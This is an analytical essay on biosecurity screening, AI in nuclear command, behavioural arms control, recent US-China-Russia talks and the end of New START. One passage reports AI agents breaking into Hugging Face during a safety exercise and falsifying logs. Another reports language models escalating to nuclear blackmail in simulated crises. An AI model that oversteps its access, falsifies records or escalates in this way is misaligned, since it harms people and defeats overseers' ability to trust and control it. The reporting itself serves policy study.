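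Industry support for mandatory screening of DNA orders is unusually strong. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents a June 2026 open letter whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, as well as leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. DNA makers that already screen would gain from a rule that makes their competitors do the same. AI developers would gain from a safeguard that someone else operates, so their support alone does not show that DNA orders are the best place for a safeguard.

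Screening in other countries matters because a buyer can order from abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, points to parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American requirements could spread screening worldwide, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. This would allow near-global control without a treaty, though it would do little about suppliers that never sell to Americans.

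*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out 2030 targets for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If a buyer chose a supplier at random, and 90% of the screening suppliers caught the order, the chance of stopping it would be 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. If the buyer knew which suppliers did not screen, the chance would be close to zero. The funder therefore also wants policies and public statements that leave bad actors unsure which suppliers would let an order through.

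AI may also weaken the sequence check. Gammack warns that databases of known threats become less reliable when AI can design dangerous sequences that do not closely resemble anything in nature. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening software against such designs. Customer checks do not depend on resemblance, but at present a suspicious sequence is usually what prompts a closer look at the customer.

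### The argument that science is not the driver

Cross and Carus dispute the idea that advances in biology, AI and robotics will push states towards biological weapons. They call this technological determinism, the belief that people adopt a capability because it exists, whatever their politics and needs, and cite *Bio Plus X* as an example.

Their evidence is historical. Only about two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programmes since 1900. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon, and only the Soviet Union and the United States developed the means to spread agents on a large scale. Only Japan has used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. In their view, this restraint is due mainly to the weapons' poor military value and only secondarily to moral disapproval. Epidemics are unpredictable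 and can spread to the attacker's own side. States must also hide biological weapons, so they gain neither prestige nor deterrence from them. France, Britain and the United States gave theirs up and relied on nuclear weapons.

Influential scientists or security services often pressed for the programmes that did begin, sometimes before anyone had worked out a military use. In April 2025 the American government judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran remained interested in them, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns. Even counting all four countries, the total is well below the ten of the late 1970s, despite decades of progress in biology.

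Cross and Carus challenge the treaty's supporters, as well as those who fear new technology, by arguing that governments readily sign agreements against weapons they consider useless. If they are right, the BWC gained its near-universal membership partly because most states gave up little by joining, and its success is weaker evidence for the general-purpose criterion than it seems. A broad ban on something armies badly wanted, such as military AI, would be a harder test of the criterion.

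Cross and Carus's count of biological weapons programmes is less certain than it looks. They stress that intelligence services have often misjudged such programmes and can hardly detect small covert ones, so a low number of known programmes may partly reflect poor detection. The weapons' past uselessness is also an imperfect guide to their future if new tools make them more precise. Cross and Carus consider assassination, sabotage and attacks on crops the more likely uses, and better targeting and delivery would make such attacks more effective.

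The criticism of *Bio Plus X* is only partly fair, because Brockmann and colleagues wrote about what the technologies could make easier, stressed the remaining barriers and did not predict an arms race. *Bio Plus X* deals mostly with how hard such weapons would be to make, while its critics deal mostly with whether governments want them. The two accounts largely agree about practical skill. Cross and Carus wrote in October 2025 that the effect of AI on less skilled people was untested and unproven. The trial that Hong and colleagues published four months later supports their caution about beginners, though only for AI models from mid-2025.

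Most of this criticism does not weaken the case for DNA screening, which rests on the danger from individuals and small groups rather than on an arms race between states. Cross and Carus think that only groups hoping to bring about an apocalypse would want to cause a pandemic, and that searches have found no such group today. Screening is insurance against a group that nobody has found. It would do much less against a government, which could make its own DNA.

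### Using the same technologies to support the ban

AI and digital records may also help with the BWC's oldest weakness, the lack of reliable information about what its parties are doing. Smith and colleagues, in their SIPRI paper of March 2026, look at two technologies. One is AI. The other is distributed ledgers, shared records in which later changes are easy to detect, of which blockchains are the best-known kind. They consider three tasks:

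- In laboratories, AI could compare inventories, entry logs and equipment records and flag discrepancies between inspections by national regulators, which are periodic and which many regulators postponed during the COVID-19 pandemic.
- In export control, AI could help to classify goods and check buyers, and a ledger could show whether anyone had altered the document in which a buyer states the intended use.
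- In reporting, AI could collect information from several ministries, compare it with earlier reports and draft a new one for officials to check.

Drug makers and customs services already use similar tools, but Smith and colleagues found no use of them so far in BWC reporting. Better software could help governments that fail to report because they lack staff, and that might otherwise look evasive. It would do little about a state that reports falsely, because a ledger can prove that a document has not changed since it was entered but not that it was accurate. Poorer countries may also be unable to run such systems, and officials may become less familiar with the data behind the reports they sign.

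In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust" to enforce the BWC. Smith and colleagues regard such systems as largely conceptual. AI could search scientific papers, satellite images and the parties' own reports for anomalies, but those sources are incomplete, and peaceful and forbidden research often look alike. Unlike the chemical treaty, the BWC has no inspection body to investigate suspicions raised by an AI system, and no agreed procedure for the accused state to contest them.

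## Nuclear command systems, AI, cyber operations and space sensors

Governments have hardly begun to write rules for nuclear command systems. These are the sensors, headquarters and communication links through which a government learns of an attack and gives orders to its nuclear forces. Hackers, anti-satellite weapons, AI software and fast missiles can all affect these systems, and no treaty deals with the four together. Some specialists therefore propose rules of conduct that would forbid interfering with another country's nuclear command by any means.

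### What the systems do

Nuclear command systems are also known as nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Infrared sensors on satellites in high orbit detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch. Ground radars pick up the missile later and show roughly where it is heading. Staff at a headquarters compare the satellite and radar data and brief the head of state, whose decision then has to reach submarines, bombers and missile crews, possibly while warheads are landing. The system must deliver every genuine order and never a mistaken or unauthorised one. These demands conflict because each extra check against error takes time, and a missile can fly between Russia and the United States in only about half an hour.

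On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning satellite reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had caused the false alarm. Petrov had a few minutes to think, and Soviet radars would soon have detected any real missiles. Newer technologies could remove both the time to think and the radar check.

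### How conventional weapons reach nuclear command

Many command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, did much to popularise the term "entanglement" for this. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States used satellites built to warn of a Soviet nuclear attack to spot Iraqi Scud missiles. Sharing saves money, but it gives an enemy in a conventional war a good reason to attack systems on which nuclear deterrence also depends. Acton worries that the victim could mistake such an attack for the start of a nuclear war.

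Cyber operations make this mistake easy, because an intruder who can read a network can often disrupt it too, and a victim who finds the intruder cannot easily tell which was the aim. AI adds the possibility that nobody ordered the intrusion. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, whose proposals appear in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, citing Reuters, describes a civilian case in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it.

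Warning satellites are a tempting target because countries have few of them and also use them to help defend against conventional missiles. Destroying or jamming one kills nobody, so an attacker may regard it as a mild step.

Militaries may also want AI inside their own warning systems, because software can sort satellite and radar data faster than people can. In *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (2024), Ulrich Kühn of the University of Hamburg and Heather Williams of CSIS fear that using AI in nuclear command could make accidental nuclear use more likely, even if the software is more reliable than the staff it helps.

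Fast or unusual missiles leave less time to assess a warning, decide how to respond and send an order. Kühn and Williams point to a Chinese test in 2021 that combined a hypersonic glider with a launch into low orbit, which allows a weapon to approach from an unexpected direction. Suppose a government needs ten minutes to assess a warning and ten to send an order. If the warning time falls from 30 minutes to 20, its leader's time to decide falls from ten minutes to zero. The leader then has to skip a check, delegate the decision or accept that missiles may land before the order goes out.

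### A crisis in three steps

In an invented crisis, two nuclear powers, A and B, are fighting a limited conventional war over an island. Neither wants a nuclear war.

On the first day, A's hackers enter a network that carries B's orders to its conventional missile units and some of its nuclear units. Governments spy on one another's networks in peacetime, and B could tolerate this. On the second day, A disables one of B's warning satellites because it has been helping B's ships shoot down A's conventional missiles. On the third day, A fires fast conventional missiles at an air base. B's AI software, which now has less data, reports a probable attack on B's nuclear forces.

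If its satellite and network were intact, B would check the software's report and wait. After the first two days, B's leader cannot check the report properly, has only minutes to decide, and doubts that an order would get through later.

Invented numbers show how much the sequence matters. Suppose that B's leader starts by putting the odds of a nuclear attack at 1 to 10,000. Each event is more likely if an attack is coming than if none is, and the leader multiplies the odds by that ratio:

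new odds = old odds × r₁ × r₂ × r₃

| Event | Ratio (r) | Chance of a nuclear attack, judged from this event alone | Chance after this and all earlier events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into the network | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Loss of the satellite | 20 | 0.2% | 2% |
| Warning from the AI software | 50 | 0.5% | 50% |

No event alone raises the chance above half a per cent, but together they raise it to one half.

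The leader has made an easy mistake by multiplying the ratios, which is correct only if the events are independent. Here the conventional war explains them all. A is attacking the network and the satellite for ordinary military reasons. If the leader allowed for that and used ratios of 2, 2 and 5, the chance would be only 0.2%. But because the systems are entangled, nobody in B's headquarters can be sure which explanation is right.

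The software's ratio may also be out of date. A program with a ratio of 50 might catch 95% of real attacks and raise a false alarm in 1.9% of other cases. If the false alarm rate rose tenfold in wartime, when a satellite is missing and the missiles in flight are unlike any in the training data, the ratio would fall to 5. With the first two ratios unchanged, the chance of an attack would be about 9%, but a leader relying on the peacetime ratio would still put it at 50%.

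Separate rules for each technology would be hard to write for this case. A limit on the range of conventional missiles would not protect the satellite, and a peacetime test of the AI software would not show how it performs without the satellite. If A had left the network and satellite alone, the software's warning would have raised the chance of attack to only 0.5%, and B could have checked the warning.

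### Rules about conduct

Kühn and Williams, who have developed the idea of behavioural arms control most fully, define it as informal efforts to reduce military risk by focusing on actions that can lead to escalation. They start from the premise that "classical nuclear arms control is dead", because Washington and Moscow had abandoned or suspended most of their treaties, China had never joined them, and a divided Congress made it hard for an American president to conclude new ones.

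They want it to be informal, with states making joint or unilateral declarations instead of signing a treaty. Their model is the parallel cuts in short-range nuclear weapons that Washington and Moscow announced at the end of the Cold War. They also want it to cover several domains and countries at once, and to rest on a shared idea of responsible behaviour, which means avoiding acts that most governments regard as destabilising, such as attacking warning satellites early in a crisis.

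Such a promise covers hacking, jamming, lasers and missiles equally, as well as methods nobody has invented yet. The general-purpose criterion in the Biological Weapons Convention is similarly broad. Drafters need not predict which technologies will interact, as long as they can name the dangerous act.

The approach also has precedents from the 1970s. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of signs of interference with their warning systems, if it could create a risk of nuclear war. A year later they adopted safety rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea. *From declaration to feasibility*, a European Council on Foreign Relations paper, gives a later example of how such arrangements work. On 11 September 2001, the American centre for exchanging nuclear messages reassured Moscow that the heightened state of American defences was not aimed at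 Russia.

Kühn and Williams thought this might suit China better than limits on numbers. Beijing had refused to negotiate verifiable limits on its nuclear arsenal, but it took part in more than a dozen multilateral agreements on arms control and disarmament, and it and Russia already notified each other of missile launches. They acknowledged that China might not be interested in any bilateral arms control with Washington, that American allies might fear Beijing would use it to divide them, and that countries in the Global South might see it as pressure to take sides.

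They also ask who decides what counts as responsible. The United States and its allies wrote most of the recent guidelines, and some scholars argue that informal rules favour powerful states because such rules constrain them less. A ban on attacking warning satellites would also protect the satellites' conventional uses, so it would most help the country whose armed forces rely most on satellites. A rival that planned to offset American conventional strength by attacking those satellites would give up more than it gained.

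### Three proposed rules

The most common proposals concern cyber attacks, satellites and human control. They differ in how easily another country could detect a breach:

| Rule | What would reveal a breach | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| No cyber operations against nuclear command | The victim finds the intrusion and works out who was responsible | Attacks by other means |
| Keep-out zones around high-altitude satellites | Telescopes and radars track a satellite entering the zone | Jamming, lasers, hacking and missiles from the ground |
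| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Little that outsiders could observe | AI in warning, planning and targeting |

Sisson proposes a narrower version of the cyber rule, under which only humans could authorise AI-enabled attacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure. This would allow deliberate attacks but prevent ones that nobody ordered. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, whose proposals appeared alongside hers in September 2026, would ban AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously or deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons.

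A complete ban on cyber operations would be harder to keep. Intelligence services want to know whether a rival is preparing a nuclear attack, and each government will tend to see its own spying as a precaution. Entanglement also makes the boundary uncertain, because one network may carry both conventional and nuclear orders. Telling a rival that such a network is off limits reveals its importance, but keeping quiet risks an attack by someone who doesn't know it carries nuclear orders.

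A keep-out zone would be the easiest rule for outsiders to check. A Carnegie proposal would set the distance at 700 kilometres around high-altitude satellites. Many warning satellites occupy the geostationary ring, about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, where a satellite stays over the same point on the ground. On that ring, 700 kilometres is slightly less than one degree of the circle. A satellite drifting at one degree a day, a common pace for one changing position, would need almost a day to cover that distance. The owner of the protected satellite would have time to ask questions and perhaps to move it, although a rival willing to burn more fuel could arrive sooner.

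The geostationary ring has room for only a limited number of satellites with such protection. A zone that extends 700 kilometres to either side takes up about 1.9 degrees, so about 190 zones would fill the ring, which several hundred working satellites already share. Governments would need a short list of protected satellites or exceptions for existing neighbours. The rule would not prevent attacks from a distance, so it complements a ban on interference but cannot replace one.

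Rules like these can make a breach more alarming, because losing a warning satellite is stronger evidence of an attack if both countries have promised to leave such satellites alone. In the invented crisis, the ratio for the lost satellite might be 100 instead of 20. The stronger evidence is useful when it deters an attacker but dangerous when a satellite fails by accident, so the rules would need a way for the two governments to ask each other quickly what happened. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, partly because automated exchanges in cyberspace could escalate too fast for people to intervene.

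### What human control covers

Governments find it easy to promise human control of nuclear weapons because no nuclear power is known to have given AI the authority to launch them. When the United States and China made this promise in 2024, Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said that neither country was about to hand over control and called the principle "a good place to start" (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024).

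The promise covers only the final decision. In the invented crisis, a human leader makes that decision, so B would be keeping its word even though it relied on a mistaken warning from its software. An officer who has four minutes to confirm a machine's assessment, with no other sensor to compare it with, is also exercising human control under a definition loose enough for any government to accept. Jiang therefore wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they do not use the same words for different degrees of automation. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, whom The Straits Times also cites, regards the 2024 promise as an important point of agreement but sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

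France, Britain and the United States had already promised more in a July 2022 paper for the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. Extending that promise to China and Russia would address much of the objection, at least on paper.

Simulations suggest why the final decision should stay with people. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three leading language models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95% of the scenarios, according to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article on the Russian news site Pravda.Ru. The simulations put models in the role of a head of state, which governments say they will not do, and did not measure how well an AI system would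 sort radar data or how far a worried leader would trust it. Language models also respond strongly to how a scenario is described, so the 95% figure is a warning about letting them make decisions, not an estimate of how often they would escalate in a real crisis.

Human control is hard to verify because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect software. Pravda.Ru lists physical safeguards that experts suggest, including a one-way data link from intelligence systems to the command centre, where a person must handle the data, and a mechanical launch system that needs two keys. A country could show visitors this equipment without revealing its software, but visitors could not be sure that the country used the same equipment everywhere, and nuclear powers are reluctant to show anyone their command centres.

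### What governments have agreed

Informal rules on space and AI have spread since 2021. That December, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution initiated by Britain on responsible behaviour in space, and by the end of 2023 almost 50 states had endorsed an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Kühn and Williams call this trend a "behavioural turn" in arms control. The declarations leave each government to judge its own conduct.

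Biden and Xi made the first joint American and Chinese statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima in November 2024. The White House said they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*). The two countries had held their first formal talks on AI that May, but talks on nuclear arms had stalled after a single round in November 2023. The think tank Chatham House wrote in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) that the statement mattered most as proof that major powers could agree on the subject at all.

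In December 2025, according to Pravda.Ru, the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, which calls for human control of nuclear command systems and says that AI should not start a nuclear strike on its own. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, and these states objected that its vague wording could restrict military development. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, so the vote had little consequence for them. Their response suggests that the nuclear powers prefer to write such promises themselves, in terms as narrow as those agreed in Lima.

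The next opportunity was the five-yearly conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In May 2026 Chatham House noted reports of an emerging consensus there. The conference ended on 22 May with no agreed document, and the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) concludes that it failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. The failure was not specific to AI, since the members could not agree even on a draft that the chair had cut down to the treaty's most basic principles.

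In September, Xi visited the White House, and the United States and China agreed to create a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China added in its account that "AI must be kept under human control", quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The article compares these arrangements to confidence-building measures, the voluntary steps Cold War rivals took to make their conduct easier to interpret. It does not regard them as AI arms control, because they include no verification or enforcement and restrain neither country's technology.

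A broader agreement seemed possible in November. On the 11th, the South China Morning Post reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that American, Chinese and Russian officials had spent weeks preparing a possible meeting of their presidents at a summit in Shenzhen. The fullest retelling is in Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*, a Portuguese newspaper article. AI in nuclear command was the main subject on which they hoped to agree, and the proposals included:

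- a promise to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use
- a joint statement against nuclear war
- advance notice of missile launches
- a ban on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems.

*США, Китай і Росія готують переговори про ШІ та ядерну зброю*, on the Ukrainian site Головне в Україні, reports that one of the newspaper's sources called the promise on AI an easy result because it would largely repeat existing positions. The site described a ban on cyber attacks as less likely. Russia was the most reluctant and had never publicly endorsed the American and Chinese position on human control. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* attributes Russia's caution to fear of losing military freedom of action.

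Xi, Trump and Putin met for 80 minutes on 19 November, and their declaration contained none of these rules except the statement against nuclear war. One of its four points concerns nuclear weapons, according to the full text in Newsbomb's *Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί* (2026). The leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They did not mention AI. Putin said afterwards that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, while Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

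Russian reluctance may explain why the leaders dropped even the easy promise, since the other two governments had made it two years earlier. But the declaration was short and vague on every subject, and preparations had been slow, so the leaders may have run out of time.

Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, was unimpressed. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the three countries had made the same statement with France and Britain in 2022, and that the five have discussed nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, a Polish analysis, adds that China gained status from the meeting without making any commitment on its arsenal, nuclear testing or AI in nuclear systems.

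There were small signs of movement. Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Xi's statement omitted China's usual condition that the two larger powers must first make deep cuts. Notice of missile launches may be the most likely next step, because the United States and Russia already notify each other, as do Russia and China. It is unclear how far China already notifies other countries. The European Council on Foreign Relations says that Beijing notified Washington before its missile test in the Pacific in July 2026, while the Ukrainian account says that critics faulted China for not giving the standard notice. An agreed procedure would define what counts as standard notice.

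### Whether AI talks can carry nuclear risk reduction

In a November paper launching a research project, Perry World House (2026), a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that three major nuclear powers with unresolved disputes are unlikely to rebuild Cold War arms control. But it sees momentum for cooperation in concern about AI, and this cooperation has already made modest progress on nuclear risks. It suggests that nuclear risk reduction could "piggyback" on that momentum, and that AI in nuclear systems may be easier to agree on than other AI or nuclear questions.

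Events from 2024 to 2026 partly support this. Washington and Beijing agreed on human control while their nuclear talks were stalled, and in September 2026 they arranged to discuss AI incidents. Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders, so a channel set up for AI could also serve in a nuclear crisis. The outcome in Shenzhen is evidence against it, because the promise on AI, which was supposed to be the easy subject, did not survive, while the nuclear statement did.

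Perry World House argues that an agreement on military AI could last even though the technology changes quickly, because how fast militaries adopt a technology matters more than how fast it improves. Armed forces take years to fit a new tool into training, doctrine and routine, so an agreement made now would still apply to the systems they are gradually introducing. The paper also argues that AI's commercial origins help, because negotiators can refer to standards and tests that companies have already made public.

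This argument is convincing for software inside nuclear command, where the consequences of a mistake encourage caution, but weaker for conventional targeting. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. Conventional forces that adopt AI quickly can threaten an entangled command system even if the nuclear forces on both sides adopt it slowly.

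The argument is weakest for cyber operations, where the attacker's pace matters and the attacker may not be an army. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 came from tests of their own unreleased models. An agreement that relies on nuclear staffs working slowly would not slow that kind of discovery. A rule against interfering with nuclear command would still apply to how states used such discoveries, which is a reason to prefer rules on conduct to rules on particular AI systems.

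Perry World House says that governments have found it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons on its own, though they have not formally renounced one. In its view, the military consequences of AI depend on the organisations that use it, so useful agreements would have to cover training, testing and procedures as well as the final decision. Such agreements are harder to negotiate than a statement about human control, and they would require China to discuss routines it prefers to keep secret. Portal Obronny explains that secrecy is part of China's deterrent, because its smaller arsenal has to survive a first strike and information about it could help an attacker choose targets.

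The American and Chinese channel for AI incidents will show whether the two governments can turn principles into procedures. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. On 17 November, with the next round of talks due that month, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

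## After New START: trades between different kinds of weapon

When the leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen in November 2026, no treaty limited the size of any of their nuclear forces. The last such treaty, New START, had expired on 5 February. It had capped the long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia kept ready for use, but left out most of the technologies that now worry the two governments. Some specialists would replace it with asymmetric trades, in which each side limits a different kind of weapon. Others would start with smaller steps, such as exchanging plans or allowing inspections.

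### What New START counted

The treaty's text, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, gave each country seven years to get below three ceilings:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers
- 700 deployed intercontinental missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not.

Each country chose its own mix of weapons within these ceilings. The State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the 800 ceiling guarded against a country keeping spare launchers in reserve for a sudden expansion.

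START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. New START instead counted the re-entry vehicles (the casings that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere) actually on each missile, including any that held conventional explosive. It counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither country kept its bombers loaded, and the negotiators thought bombers were too slow for a first strike.

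Under New START, each side could make 18 inspections a year. In up to ten of them, inspectors chose a missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, which were covered to hide their design.

The treaty had only one binding rule that linked offence to defence. Neither country could put interceptors in launchers built for long-range missiles, or long-range missiles in launchers built for interceptors. Five converted silos in California were exempt.

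### New types, new kinds and hypersonic weapons

Article V of New START treated "new types" and "new kinds" of weapon differently. A new type was a missile or bomber that fitted the treaty's definitions, so it counted automatically. A new kind was a weapon of strategic range that did not fit them. If one country thought the other was developing a new kind, it could raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission, but the other could go on deploying the weapon while they talked. Agreed Statement D to the ABM Treaty had been stricter, barring either country from deploying a new kind of missile defence without the other's consent.

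The United States also narrowed the article during the negotiations by saying it would not regard future non-nuclear weapons of strategic range as new kinds unless they met the treaty's existing definitions. American negotiators left this gap on purpose because the United States was then interested in such weapons itself, including hypersonic gliders that could strike deep inside an enemy's territory.

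A rocket launches a hypersonic glide vehicle, which then separates and steers towards its target at more than five times the speed of sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that ordinary ballistic warheads are just as fast. But a glider can change course, which makes it hard to predict where it is going and to aim interceptors at it. Hypersonic cruise missiles reach similar speeds with air-breathing engines.

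Melamed and Rusten (2019), in *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, worked out how the treaty would apply to six new Russian weapons:

| Weapon | What it is | Position under New START |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmat | Heavy intercontinental missile | Missile and warheads counted |
| Avangard | Nuclear-armed hypersonic glider | Counted as a warhead when carried on an intercontinental missile |
| Kinzhal | Air-launched missile of intermediate range | Not counted, because the MiG-31K aircraft that carries it is not a heavy bomber |
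| Tsirkon | Hypersonic cruise missile with a range of about 500 km | Not counted, because its range is too short |
| Poseidon | Nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed torpedo | Outside the definitions, but open to discussion as a new kind |
| Burevestnik | Nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed cruise missile | Outside the definitions, but open to discussion as a new kind |

The treaty covered Russia's Avangard glider only because it covered the missile that carries it. The warhead ceiling even gave Russia a small incentive to deploy the Avangard. An SS-19 missile that could hold six ballistic warheads reportedly carries only one Avangard, which leaves room under the ceiling for up to five warheads elsewhere. American gliders were outside the treaty because they are non-nuclear and the programmes now concentrate on shorter ranges. China's DF-17, a glider-carrying missile with a range of 1,500 to 2,000 kilometres,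 was outside because China never joined.

Specialists disagreed about whether the Kinzhal belonged in a treaty like New START. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2019) treated it, like the Avangard, as a pressing subject for negotiators, because Russia would probably deploy it while the treaty was in force. Melamed and Rusten compared it to American fighters such as the F-35, which the treaty also left out. They argued for extending New START, since they expected neither the Poseidon nor the Burevestnik to be in service before 2026. On this view, the treaty's gaps would matter little while it lasted but a good deal for its successor.

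### The expiry

The treaty had lost much of its value three years before it ended. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to defeat Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped exchanging data but said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The two countries had already used the one extension the treaty allowed (Congressional Research Service, *Extension of New START Central Limits*, 2026).

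In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the ceilings for another year if the United States did the same, though he did not offer to resume data exchanges. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he wrote that the United States should instead negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Six days later Russian officials said that Russia would stay within the old ceilings as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

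This conditional promise is about all that is left of the limits. The two countries still carry out some older agreements on reducing nuclear risks, but inspectors can no longer confirm how many warheads a Russian or American missile carries. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) described six months without any arms control between them, and in December Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association wrote that there were still no negotiations.

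Russia and the United States blame each other for the end of New START. Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said that Washington wanted to be free to use its reserve nuclear capability, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026). Both countries have spare warheads they could add to existing missiles, so the charge applies to Russia too. Kimball blames Trump for not trying to negotiate a successor.

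### What a warhead ceiling leaves out

In the invented example of 1,000 warheads, a state's deterrent depended on N × s − D, where N was the number of warheads, s the share that would survive a first strike and D the number that defences could stop. New START capped N, but Russia and China now worry mostly about the share that would survive and the number that defences could stop.

The main threat to D is Golden Dome. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a defence for the whole United States, including interceptors in space, meant to counter attacks from major powers as well as smaller ones such as North Korea. The Congressional Research Service notes that experts disagree about its cost and whether it would work. Some Russian officials have suggested that new American defences could make Russia less willing to keep to limits.

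Precise conventional missiles and better detection of mobile launchers threaten nuclear forces without adding to any count of nuclear warheads. These developments and missile defences also reinforce one another. Some analysts quoted by the Congressional Research Service think China built its gliders out of fear that American hypersonic weapons might destroy much of its nuclear force and missile defences might then intercept the surviving missiles.

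Washington's main complaint is about the number of warheads. China has about 600, compared with 3,700 in the American stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian one, according to Council on Foreign Relations figures cited by Portal Obronny. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China might have more than 1,000 by 2030. If the United States and Russia each stayed at 1,550 deployed warheads and China deployed 1,000, the United States would face 2,550 warheads with 1,550 of its own. Whether it would need more depends on what they are for. Retaliation requires only that enough warheads survive an attack, whereas a plan to destroy other countries' missiles on the ground requires more warheads as the number of targets grows.

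The United States and Russia would both like a broader treaty, but they want to add different things to it. In 2021 talks, the United States wanted to include all Russian nuclear weapons, including the short-range ones that New START did not limit, while Russia proposed discussing non-nuclear weapons, missile defence and space. On 20 October 2026, Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov called the lack of a treaty extremely dangerous and urged early talks, but said Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

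China objects to joining while the gap is so wide. Its foreign ministry has called three-way disarmament talks "neither reasonable nor realistic". A freeze at present levels would make China's inferiority permanent, and the data exchanges needed to verify it would breach the secrecy its deterrent relies on. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang argued in 2013 that China deterred attack largely by leaving an enemy unsure whether a first strike would destroy every Chinese weapon. Portal Obronny concludes that China's resistance follows from its doctrine, so a better offer would not overcome it. China also wants the United States to give up missile defence.

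There may be room for bargaining over numbers. The Arms Control Association reports that on the morning of the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 weapons. That would leave about 1,700 American warheads, nearly three times China's total. Trump said such a cut would be "a hard thing" for him to do.

### Counting gliders

The smallest change would be to bring gliders into the old model. A successor to New START could count every glider on a missile of strategic range as one warhead, whatever it carried, and drop the American exception for non-nuclear weapons. Inspectors could count gliders on a missile much as they used to count re-entry vehicles.

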